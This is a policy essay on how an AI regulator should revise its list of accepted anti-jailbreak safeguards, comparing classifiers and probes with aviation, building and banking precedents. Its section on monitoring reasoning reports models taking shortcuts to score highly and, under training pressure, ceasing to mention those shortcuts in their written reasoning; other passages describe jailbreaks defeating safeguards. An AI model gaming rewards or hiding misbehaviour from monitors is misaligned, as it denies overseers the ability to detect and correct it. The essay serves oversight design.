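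Boeing asked for a wider change in 1980 because its new twin-engine 767 could cross the Atlantic far more cheaply than a jumbo jet. Lynn Helms, the head of the FAA, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he agreed. His main concern, more than both engines failing, was that one engine couldn't keep the aircraft flying while also powering its electrics, hydraulics and de-icing. Boeing responded by adding a fourth electrical generator and cargo-hold fire suppression that would last through the longest diversion. The FAA relaxed its rule in return for these safety improvements.

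The permission then grew in steps, under a programme known as ETOPS:

| Year | Longest permitted flying time from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 60 minutes | No limit set |
| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | No limit set |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | About 0.05 |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| 2007 | Over 180 minutes, on some routes | 0.01 |

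Before a 120-minute approval, each combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service, and the airline needed a year's experience with it. The airline then had to fly under the 120-minute limit for another year before it could move to 180 minutes.

DeSantis traces the 1985 figure to a draft of the FAA's guidance, but according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), a proposed rule, officials approved aircraft between 1985 and 1989 without a defined reliability standard. Instead, they required manufacturers to find and fix the cause of each engine problem. The numerical standard came with the 1988 guidance.

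If engines fail independently, the stricter limits on engine shutdowns more than offset the longer diversions that regulators allowed. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the remaining engine fails during a two-hour diversion is 2 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At 0.02, the chance over three hours is about 1 in 17,000. The first shutdown, which causes the diversion, is also less than half as likely at the lower rate.

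However, engines can also fail from a shared cause, which the FAA considered a bigger threat than independent failures. One three-engine airliner nearly lost all its engines because mechanics had made the same mistake on each of them. Airlines therefore avoid having one person service both engines of a twin-engine plane at the same time. A third engine would not have helped the 767 that ran out of fuel over Canada in 1983 after the ground crew got a unit conversion wrong. The pilot had to glide to a former air base.

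The early results were mixed. Between May 1985 and December 1986, airlines made about 13,000 extended flights and reported 25 problems. The aircraft turned back or diverted in 21 of these cases. In 1987 an FAA-commissioned review by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found no clear statement of how officials were assessing risk. It also noted that headwinds could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, although the fire suppression was designed to last little more than 120 minutes. The FAA at first resisted releasing the review, but did so in April 1988. That December, under strong pressure from manufacturers, it raised the limit to 180 minutes.

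The FAA also kept monitoring engine shutdowns after it had given approval. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the general rule that replaced the special permissions, describes how manufacturers track the shutdown rate of the world fleet over the previous 12 months, while each airline tracks its own. If an airline's rate is too high, it must investigate and report. The FAA can shorten the permitted diversion or withdraw approval, but it doesn't do so on the rate alone, because a single shutdown can put a small airline above the strictest limit. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft might accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown would give it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours.

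Extended flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, engine shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, at most half the rate the FAA had once thought was the best the industry could achieve. The 2007 rule also applied many of the programme's requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines flying more than 180 minutes from an airport. DeSantis believes no extended flight has been lost to a danger the programme was meant to address.

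Better engines might have produced a good safety record even without the FAA's caution. Airlines outside the United States had flown the twin-engine Airbus A300 across the North Atlantic since 1976 under a looser international guideline, and Boeing told regulators that such flights had gone well.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In 1982 New Zealand's building industry complained that building controls were making construction more expensive. The government eventually replaced them with a performance-based code, which states what a building must achieve and leaves the method open. The code came fully into effect on 1 January 1993.

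The code worked much like a safe harbour. The *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) explains that the Building Industry Authority published "acceptable solutions", detailed designs that local councils had to approve. A builder could propose an "alternative solution" instead, but the council or a private certifier had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it met the code.

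The code's rules on rain required little more than that roofs and walls keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. The official method for checking the windows, doors and cladding of houses was nine lines long. Officials had much more detailed criteria for structural strength and spent more of their time on it.

Meanwhile, developers had started using monolithic cladding, which covers a house in flat panels of fibre cement, polystyrene or plaster with sealed joints. It was cheap and suited the fashionable Mediterranean style, which often left out the eaves that keep rain off the walls. When a joint failed, water got behind the panels and couldn't easily drain or dry. By 2002, about 41% of new homes had this cladding.

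The timber used for frames also changed. Until 1992 most frames were pine treated with boron, a preservative, according to building.govt.nz's *Timber in leaky buildings*. A 1995 change to the national timber standard allowed untreated pine, and builders often used it between 1998 and April 2004. Drysdale (2025), in *Changing Regulations for Treated Framing in New Zealand*, notes that untreated frames were liable to decay once they got wet and couldn't dry. Officials had allowed two changes that might each have been tolerable alone, since untreated timber is adequate in a dry wall and treated timber gives some protection in a leaking one. But a house with both changes had lost its protection against water getting in and much of its protection against rot.

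Manufacturers could have new products accredited by the Building Industry Authority, and councils then had to accept them. But by 2002 the Authority had accredited only 11 products, none of them cladding. Manufacturers said the process was slow, expensive and commercially pointless, and relied instead on private appraisals, mostly from BRANZ, the industry's research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific tests of whether rain got through the finished wall.

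Councils rarely challenged these appraisals because they lacked the staff to investigate. Some also judged employees by how many building consents they issued and how fast. Hunn and colleagues concluded that getting an alternative cladding approved had usually become "too easy".

There had been warnings from abroad before New Zealand's Building Industry Authority appointed its review in February 2002. Vancouver had stopped most construction with one type of monolithic cladding in January 1996, and North Carolina had restricted it two months later. The Authority's chairman later apologised for not telling the responsible minister about the problem before 30 April 2002, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*.

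Some frames had rotted badly within two years of construction, but the damage was hidden inside the walls. Owners feared their homes would lose value, builders feared lawsuits, and many legal settlements were confidential, so when one household discovered rot, others got little warning.

The review could only roughly estimate the scale of the problem. In one set of inspections, about 60% of 287 homes let in too much water, though critics called the sample unrepresentative. Hunn and colleagues estimated that repairing a decade's worth of affected apartments would cost NZ$120–240 million. A 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate for the government, which covered houses as well as apartments, put the number of affected homes at about 42,000, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and the total cost at about NZ$11.3 billion.

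The government brought back treated timber. Scoop's *Advancement in Combating Leaky Building Problem* describes the much more detailed acceptable solution that the Authority wrote for keeping out water. The new solution was also partly guesswork. BRANZ later acknowledged that no rigorous scientific or engineering data had supported many of its details.

The code was not the only cause of the leaks, because trade skills had declined and large sites had dozens of subcontractors with nobody clearly in charge. Companies that built standard houses to well-tried designs generally avoided leaks under the same law. Hunn and colleagues still considered the law fundamentally sound, and most of the people they interviewed wanted to keep a performance-based code.

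### Banks that measured their own risk

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the standard method, supervisors give each type of asset a risk weight. If a bank must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a $100 million loan with a weight of 100% requires $8 million of capital.

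These weights are crude, and a bank can have to hold as much capital against a loan to a sound company as against a loan to a shaky one. In the 2004 Basel II agreement, the Committee let banks use their own credit risk models if their national supervisor approved. A bank would estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, with further permission, how much the bank would lose if that happened. If its model halved the weight on the $100 million loan, the bank would need only $4 million of capital. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* estimates that about 100 banks worldwide build such models.

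Banks know their borrowers better than supervisors do, which was a good reason to use their risk estimates. But banks also profit from low estimates, and a supervisor who reads one bank's model can't easily tell whether a low estimate reflects safe loans or an optimistic model.

The Basel Committee addressed this by giving different banks the same loans to assess. *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports the results for 32 large banks. Because the loans were the same, most of the remaining differences had to come from the banks' models and from how national supervisors treated them. The banks' estimates of both default and loss varied notably.

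American Banker's *Investors Must Look Beyond Banks' Capital Ratios* gives the example of a bank with a capital ratio of 10%. The models of 22 banks would have put the ratio between 9% and 11%, which the article describes as reasonable for such a subjective measure. The other ten banks' models would have been off by as much as two points, so the same bank could have reported 8% or 12%, depending on whose model it used.

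The spread was far wider for assets that banks hold for trading. In an exercise with 15 participants, some banks calculated measures at 3% of the median and others at more than 2,500% of it, according to Risk.net's *Bank analysts spooked by huge gulfs in Basel RWA review*.

Another Risk.net article, *Basel Committee may look to floors and fixed parameters*, identifies a lack of data as one of the main causes, especially for loans to governments, which default so rarely that banks have little to check their estimates against. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) extended the work with data from 35 banks, and Investment Executive reported the committee's finding that some estimates "lack empirical support".

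In December 2017 the Committee agreed on a floor, to be phased in over several years. Banks could keep their models, but their total risk-weighted assets could not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (0.725 × the standard figure)

Suppose the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $55 billion. The bank must use $72.5 billion, and at 8% its required capital rises from $4.4 billion to $5.8 billion. A bank whose model gives $80 billion is unaffected.

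The floor limits the damage from an optimistic model without anyone having to prove which model is wrong. But a bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold more capital than it needs, and once it is at the floor, improving its model further brings it no benefit. The Committee also took 13 years after the 2004 agreement to set this floor.

### Comparing the three changes

| | Twin-engine airliners | New Zealand buildings | Bank capital |
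|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator knew at the time | Engine failure rates from years of service, and which other systems worried it | Little about how new cladding and untreated frames behaved together | That standard weights were crude; little about how far banks' models would differ |
| Did permission grow in steps? | Yes: 75, 120, 180 minutes and beyond | No | Partly: supervisors approved models bank by bank |
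| Who checked results? | Airlines and manufacturers reported, and the FAA monitored | Councils and certifiers checked plans and buildings, but nobody systematically tracked leaks | National supervisors; the Committee compared banks on the same portfolios years later |
| How quickly would failure show? | An engine shutdown shows at once | Rot could stay hidden for years | Loan losses can take years, often until a recession |
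| What happened | Shutdown rates halved as flights multiplied | Tens of thousands of damaged homes | Banks kept their models, with a floor |

Three chosen cases can't show how often such changes succeed, because disasters and celebrated successes leave long official reports while uneventful rule changes leave very little. The cases also don't prove that regulators have to expand permission in steps. The FAA exempted three-engine jets in the 1960s without a comparable series of steps, and DeSantis mentions no harm from it. The cases are more useful for showing how a change can go wrong and what a regulator could have checked.

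Engine shutdowns are rarely disasters, but they happen often enough to measure and show that a disaster has become more likely. If the classifier kept running during a provisional trial, a frontier AI regulator could similarly count the attacks that the probes missed and the classifier caught. Without the classifier, a missed jailbreak can look like an ordinary conversation and go unnoticed, like water behind a wall.

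New Zealand's experience is a reason to retest the whole system each time a safeguard changes. For example, if a developer adopts probes in March and relaxes its customer identity checks in June, the whole system should be tested after each change. The regulator should also be wary of relying on private appraisals that describe a product without testing the system around it.

A regulator could adapt the same-portfolio exercise for probes. Probes work only with the model they were trained on, so developers couldn't exchange them. But the regulator could have one red team run the same attacks against each developer's complete system, and compare the results with what each developer had predicted. If four developers using probes claimed similar protection but had very different results, the regulator would know some claims were wrong. It could do this before approving probes for everyone, rather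 than waiting years, as the Basel Committee did.

Bank supervisors could set a floor under banks' own risk estimates at 72.5% of a standard calculation. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for the risk that an AI model helps build a biological weapon, so copying the percentage would be meaningless. A fixed ceiling on successful attacks would limit reliance on developers' own estimates in the same way, as long as outside testers measured the result and developers could not use their own safety cases to raise the ceiling.

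The FAA's timetable is the hardest part to copy. A fleet of ten twin-engine aircraft would need more than three years to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, and a frontier developer may replace its model several times in that time. The FAA moved faster with the Boeing 777 in the 1990s by accepting intensive tests in place of service experience. From the start, it let the aircraft fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, while European regulators held their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. The tests could replace experience because engineers knew how earlier jet engines had failed and could check for the same faults.

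Regulators had no such history with the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. Two of these batteries failed within nine days in January 2013, less than 18 months after the aircraft entered service, and regulators grounded the fleet. DeSantis argues that such new technology needs requirements like those for extended flights. Probes are more like the battery than the engine, so tests before release could not replace a provisional trial.

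Airlines also had a strong financial reason to prevent engine failures. At a seminar in 1991, airline representatives put the average cost of one engine shutdown at $850,000, more than the estimated yearly profit from an aircraft. In New Zealand, by contrast, some housing developers liquidated their companies after selling the homes, leaving the owners with the repairs. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon would mostly harm people who are not the AI developer's customers. An AI regulator therefore can't count on developers to check their probes as thoroughly as airlines checked their engines, and would have to do more of the checking itself.

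## When should the safe harbour be revised, and by what procedure?

A regulator whose list contains only classifiers can respond to the arrival of probes in five ways.

| Response | When it fits | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the list and judge cases singly | Probes work in one developer's system, but for reasons that may not apply elsewhere | Each applicant makes its own case |
| Accept probes provisionally | Tests look good, only real use can settle the remaining doubts, and developers could quickly go back | Developers may use probes for a fixed time, under conditions |
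| Add probes beside classifiers | Both methods meet the objective, and probes have done so in several developers' systems | Developers may use either |
| Replace classifiers with probes | Probes meet the objective and classifiers no longer do | Classifier users must switch or prove their own case |
| Withdraw a method urgently | Credible evidence suggests that a listed method is failing now, and an ordinary review would take too long | The assurance ends within days, pending a full review |

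Replacing classifiers with probes on the safe harbour list combines two decisions that need different evidence. The regulator needs evidence that probes meet the objective before adding them, and evidence that classifiers fail to meet it before removing them. Suppose the objective allows 3% of attacks through, and classifiers let through 2% and probes 1%. Both methods belong on the list. If the regulator wants everyone to reach 1%, it should tighten the objective and give its reasons rather than quietly remove classifiers.

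Removing a method from the list does not ban it. A developer with an unusually good classifier could still defend it as an alternative method.

### Triggers and grounds

A regulator needs much less evidence to open a review than to change the list. Four kinds of event are good reasons to open one:

- Several developers adopt the same alternative method.
- The regulator approves the same method for one applicant after another.
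- An incident or near miss suggests that a safeguard failed.
- A new model is much more capable than the ones the regulator had in mind when it wrote the list.

These triggers start a review, but changing the list requires evidence about the objective, such as a paired test or a measured failure rate above the ceiling. For example, if an incident happened because an employee switched the classifier off, that would be a reason to check how companies control their safeguards, but not to remove classifiers from the list.

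The EU code already uses triggers like these for developers' safety frameworks. Under Measure 1.3, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, a developer must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Examples include a serious incident involving a similar model, a safeguard that has become much less effective, and a material change in a model's capabilities. Incidents at other companies count, so one developer's failure can prompt others to review their safeguards. A regulator could apply the same triggers to its list of accepted methods.

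It would also need someone to watch for them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit. The Office has since done some of this work. According to Uuk, in November 2026 it presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

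### Should a set number of adopters force a review?

A regulator could commit to opening a review once a certain number of developers have adopted the same alternative to an accepted method. This would be predictable and cheap, and officials could not put off an awkward question for years because they were busy or because companies using the old method had lobbied them.

But a high threshold would delay the review. If one developer switches every three months, a threshold of four triggers the review nine months after the first switch, when most of the industry already depends on the new method. A threshold of two triggers it after three months. Even two can be too many if the first developer to switch has found a serious flaw in the accepted method.

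Developers could also manipulate the count. Four companies that wanted probes on the list could each install them on a minor model and report adoption. They might agree to switch in the same month, though that could breach competition law. Companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same technique different names, and a fourth developer could delay its switch to keep the total at three. Martino Lena's complaint that developers work to their own definitions applies here too, because officials can't count the users of a method until they agree on how to define it.

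A stricter definition of adoption would help by excluding token installations. The regulator could count a developer as having adopted probes only if its most capable model would exceed the limit on successful attacks with the probes switched off.

The best protection against gaming is to limit what the number of adopters can trigger. If two adopters trigger a mandatory review and nothing more, companies that fake adoption gain only an examination of their method. Fake adoptions would still waste some staff time, which matters for a small office. The regulator should also be free to open a review with one adopter or none, so a company that hides its switch can't count on avoiding one. The list should not change automatically when a method gains enough adopters, since a majority's choice can be worth as little as one developer's judgement.

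### How fast existing procedures move

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026, and about ten weeks later, in early September, people were arguing about the safety of its successor, Astra. Procedures for revising lists of methods take much longer than that.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the EU code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office may also update the code in response to new technology, changes in risk or experience with the rules, and it "may propose a streamlined process".

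The idea of emergency updates came from the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter, independent experts whom the Commission had appointed. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to publish an updating mechanism together with the code. The mechanism would have allowed updates with immediate effect, but "only in very rare and exceptional cases". The FAQ contains no such procedure.

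An emergency update would also fit awkwardly into a voluntary code. The European Commission plans to invite signatories to sign each new version, and they can withdraw at any time. It is unclear what would happen to a company that kept to the old text. If a listed safeguard suddenly failed, the AI Office would probably have to rely on guidance and on its power to demand corrective measures. Guidance can also be slow. The Commission published its report on how to interpret Commitment 8 more than 15 months after the code.

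The EU has a much older system for factories and power plants, based on "best available techniques". Under its 2010 Industrial Emissions Directive, officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data on how well existing techniques work. The Commission then publishes a reference document and adopts binding conclusions, which usually include a range of emission levels that plants can achieve with the best techniques. Authorities use these conclusions to set limits in each plant's permit, but they may not prescribe a particular technology. A technique counts as "available" only if an industry can use it at scale and at reasonable cost, so one promising pilot plant is not enough.

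The directive's aim is to update each document within eight years, and existing plants then have up to four years to comply. For large power plants, the update took eleven years, from the original document in 2006 to the new conclusions in 2017, and existing plants had until 2021 to comply.

**American air-toxics standards.** The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its limits for hazardous air pollutants on the cleanest plants rather than typical ones. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, explained in a case about industrial boilers that a new boiler must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar one. Existing boilers must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%. The EPA then considers whether it can set limits stricter than these minimums, or "beyond the floor". The limits apply to emissions, and companies choose their own equipment.

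Congress chose this approach because the EPA had struggled to set limits based on health. Nobody was sure which pollutants were dangerous, according to the court opinion on FindLaw. A regulator of frontier AI has a similar problem. It can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, but it can compare how well companies' safeguards work.

The 12% rule doesn't transfer easily to seven companies, since 12% of seven is less than one. For industries with fewer than 30 sources, the average covers the best five, according to the EPA (2015). Suppose one red team tests all seven developers and finds that these shares of attacks get through:

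0.5%, 0.8%, 1.0%, 1.5%, 1.7%, 2.5% and 6.0%

The average of the best five is 1.1%, and only three developers meet it. A new model would have to match the best figure, 0.5%. But this average leaves out only the two worst performers of the industry's seven developers. A regulator that wanted to follow the leaders could average the best two, which would give 0.65%.

A best-performer rule would loosen the limit if the whole industry became more dangerous. If every company's failure rate were ten times higher, the limit would rise to 11%. The rule can therefore tighten a fixed ceiling but shouldn't replace it. Developers might also hold back good results if each one led to a stricter limit.

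Regulators would need a common test to rank developers in this way, and such tests are becoming available. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* describes a public ranking of 20 models by the AI security company Gray Swan, based on how often each took a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. The rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Gray Swan ranked models rather than developers, and Google has several models, so a best-performer rule would have to specify which one represents the company.

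The American standards change slowly. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review them at least every eight years, but in *Association of Battery Recyclers v. EPA* (2013) the D.C. Circuit held that the agency doesn't have to recalculate the floor when it does. Lawsuits cause further delay. The D.C. Circuit threw out the standards for brick kilns in 2007 (Justia) and sent a later version back to the agency in 2018.

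| Procedure | Example | Time taken | New models in that time, at one every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Publication to the latest date for a first review | 2 years | About 10 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal in 2021 to publication in 2024 | 3 years | About 16 |
| Best available techniques | Power plants, from the first document to new conclusions | 11 years | About 57 |
| US air-toxics standards | Brick kilns, between the two court decisions | 11 years | About 57 |

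The Act won't take full effect until 2028. Its dates are from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Fixed-interval reviews are still useful as a backstop for methods that never trigger a review. For frontier AI, the interval should probably be about a year, with triggered reviews in between, each with a deadline. The regulator could have 30 days to decide whether a trigger deserves a full review and 120 days to finish it, including a short period for comments on a draft decision. Two new models might still be released before the review ends, so the decision would have to state what developers must retest when they release a new model.

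### An accepted method can stop working unnoticed

A method can also fail while every report on it looks normal. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can use another model to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This is a plausible candidate for a list of accepted methods, but it works only as long as the model writes down what it is doing.

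In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described what happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

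Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. The behaviour would have got worse and the monitor would have lost much of its value, but a developer that relied on reading the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, and one that only counted suspicious words would have seen a dramatic one.

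This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause.

Similar accidents have affected models that people use. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, to the training reward in about 8% of episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research suspects that the accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on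 monitoring the chain of thought in its risk report.

Redwood thinks someone who checked 100 random training samples would probably have caught the error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A regulator that asked for such a check would catch common faults with little effort, but would need another test for rare ones. Redwood suggests altering the written reasoning in a large number of samples and checking that the reward stays the same.

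A change in a model's design could weaken the method without any mistake in training. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covered reports that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its internal values through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. In a 2025 paper, he and his co-authors had asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models. In the EU, such a report would go to the AI Office under the code, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

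To check whether a listed monitoring method still works, regulators could ask developers to plant known examples of misbehaviour and measure how many the monitor catches. They shouldn't judge the method by how many problems it reports, because that number falls both when a model behaves better and when the monitor misses more misbehaviour. Developers should repeat the test for every new model and after any large change in training, even if they have used the method for years without trouble.

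### Time to switch, and liability for the past

If the regulator takes classifiers off the list, developers that still use them need time to change. Appendix 2.2 of the EU code is a useful precedent. It lets a developer skip some work, such as an outside evaluation, for a model about as safe as a "safe reference model" that has already been through the full process. If the reference model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or do all the work it skipped.

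A safe harbour could treat the removal of classifiers from its list in the same way. Each developer would have six months to adopt a method still on the list or prove that its own classifier meets the objective.

But at the pace of summer 2026, six months is long enough to release two new models. The regulator should therefore give the extra time only to models already in use, and apply the new list to any model released after the decision. Developers should still have to stay within the limit on successful attacks while they change methods. A developer whose classifier had fallen behind would have to protect the public in some other way until it switched, for example by answering detailed biology questions only for vetted users.

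The EU was more generous when its rules were new. Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year, which Mätzler calls a grace period. The European Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement all the measures, especially those on cybersecurity. Replacing one safeguard takes less work than building a whole compliance system, so it should not need a year.

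A developer that used classifiers while they were on the list should not face a penalty because the regulator later removed them. Otherwise the list would offer developers little certainty. The regulator can commit to this in its own enforcement, but only legislation can reliably protect developers from private lawsuits.

American employment law has a protection of this kind. Under the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, an employer that relied in good faith on a written ruling from the federal wage regulator has a defence against claims for back pay, even if the regulator later rescinds the ruling. A similar rule for AI should exclude a developer that knew its classifier was failing and didn't disclose it. The rule should also let the regulator order a repair, since that protects future users without punishing past conduct.

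A small developer may be unable to adopt the new method because it lacks the engineers to build and maintain probes. The code's recitals allow smaller companies simpler ways to comply, in proportion to their size. A regulator could give such a company technical help, or let it keep using classifiers on less capable models. The regulator shouldn't accept a higher risk because the company is small, since an equally capable model can help a terrorist just as much whoever built it.

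Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the probes or the classifier, so neither method works for developers that publish their weights, and replacing one with the other makes little difference to them. They would need to build safeguards into the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, and test whether those safeguards survive further training by a hostile user. If no safeguard meets the objective, the developer would have to keep that model's weights private. That would hurt researchers and smaller companies that build on open models, and the regulator should consider this when it sets the objective.

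If all seven developers move to probes, one new attack could work against all of them. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that someone finds such an attack on probes, and an independent 5% chance that someone finds one on classifiers. If all seven developers use probes, the chance that all of them are exposed is 5%. If four use probes and three use classifiers, that chance falls to 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), but the chance that at least some are exposed rises from 5% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²).

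For biological weapons, this makes diversity between companies less valuable than it looks. An attacker needs only one model that will help, and would go to whichever company was exposed. Diversity between companies does help society recover, because officials could restrict the exposed models while people who depend on AI moved to the others. Diversity within each company offers better protection. If a developer runs both safeguards, and either can block an answer, an attacker has to beat both. If their flaws are independent, the yearly chance of that is 0.25%. The true figure would be higher, because some attacks will work on both safeguards.

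When probes become the main method, a regulator could keep classifiers on the list of accepted methods as a second layer, even if classifiers are no longer good enough on their own. The extra protection would have to justify the cost.

### The seven developers, month by month

Suppose the objective allows at most 3% of attacks through, and all seven developers begin with classifiers that let through 2%.

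In January, one developer applies to use probes on its most capable model. In paired tests, the probes let through 1.8%. The regulator approves them for that developer only, publishes its reasons and leaves the list unchanged. In April, a second developer wins approval for probes, which obliges the regulator to open a review.

By August, test results at both companies are below 3%, but attackers have had only a few months to study probes. The regulator accepts probes provisionally for a year, with classifiers still running in the background to record what the probes miss. Two more developers switch in the autumn on the same terms, so four of the seven now use probes, but the list still hasn't changed.

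A year after the provisional acceptance, probes have stayed below 3% at three companies. At the fourth, the rate has risen to 5% because the company updated its model without retraining its probes. The regulator adds probes to the list beside classifiers because they worked at the other three companies, but the failure leads it to require that developers retest them after every update. The fourth company must go back to blocking answers with its classifier until its probes pass.

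That October, a much more capable model appears and triggers another review. The red team finds that new jailbreaks get past the classifiers 9% of the time at the three companies that still rely on them, and retraining doesn't bring the rate below 3%. These results are grounds for removal. In February the regulator replaces classifiers with probes as the method that is sufficient on its own, and keeps classifiers as a second layer. New models must follow the revised list at once, and the three companies have six months for their existing models. They had already limited detailed biology answers to vetted users when the test results came in.

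Two of the developers install probes by May. The third proves that its classifier and vetting together keep the risk acceptable, and continues to use both as an alternative method.

In June, someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the probes at all six companies that use them. The regulator confirms it within two days and withdraws probes from the list. All six companies restrict biology answers, and those that kept their classifiers turn them back on. The withdrawal will lapse after 60 days unless a full review supports it. By August, five companies have retrained their probes and passed new tests, and the regulator returns probes to the list and adds the new attack to the required tests.

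None of those five companies faces a penalty for relying on probes before June. The sixth found the same jailbreak in its own logs in April and told nobody, so it can't claim to have relied on the list in good faith.

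## Who should decide whether a new method is accepted?

In that example, one public regulator tested the probes, listed them, withdrew them and relisted them. Other proposals would give some of those decisions to a standards body, to private verifiers that compete for developers' business, or to an association of the developers themselves.

| Decider | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
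|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | Limited by government pay | Slow for general rules, fast in an emergency | Doesn't rely on developers' custom, but politicians can lean on it | Courts and the legislature |
| Standards body | Experts from many organisations | Often years | Large companies can afford to send the most people | Weak, since nobody answers for a particular decision |
| Competing verifiers | Can pay market salaries | Fast, because customers want an answer | Customers choose and pay them | The government can revoke a licence |
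| Industry association | Its members' own engineers | Fast when members agree | Poor unless outsiders control the board | A supervising agency, if there is one |

### A public regulator

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers have the deepest expertise, but argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". Under the plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would study what developers do, but wouldn't set the minimum at the industry average or automatically adopt best practice. Four developers' choice of probes would be worth examining, but wouldn't determine whether the regulator accepted the method. If a single developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator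 could raise the minimum for everyone.

ARI would eventually let private verifiers check whether a developer follows its own framework, but would never let them judge whether the framework is good enough. The government would therefore have to decide whether a developer could replace a classifier with probes, because that depends on whether the framework would be good enough with the change.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues against a single regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI companies might capture it, and so might lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies that want to hold back a competitor. Government agencies also adopt new technology slowly, and Congress may not fund them. Ball's example is the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacks money even though both parties support its work.

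The worry about other lobbies is weaker for a narrow decision like this one, and less serious than the worry about funding. Lawyers may want a human lawyer to review an AI's legal advice, but they have little reason to care whether a biology filter reads text or activations.

### A standards body

At a G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight with companies through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the proposal, provided that governments and civil society take part and the resulting standards are enforceable. A common standard could mean that a developer doesn't have to show separately in each country that the same probes work.

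Standards bodies usually work by consensus, which protects a minority from being outvoted. But with four developers using probes and three using classifiers, either group could block the other, and the committee might produce nothing for years. It could more easily agree on how to test both methods, including how many attacks to run and how to check the judge. Someone else would have to apply the test to each developer's system and decide whether to accept the method.

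### Verifiers that compete

Ball proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one and, if it passed a yearly audit, gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. The private body could withdraw the developer's protection, and the commission could withdraw the private body's licence. Ball wrote the proposal while a fellow at Fathom, whose chief executive supports the verifiers in the original FRONTIER Act.

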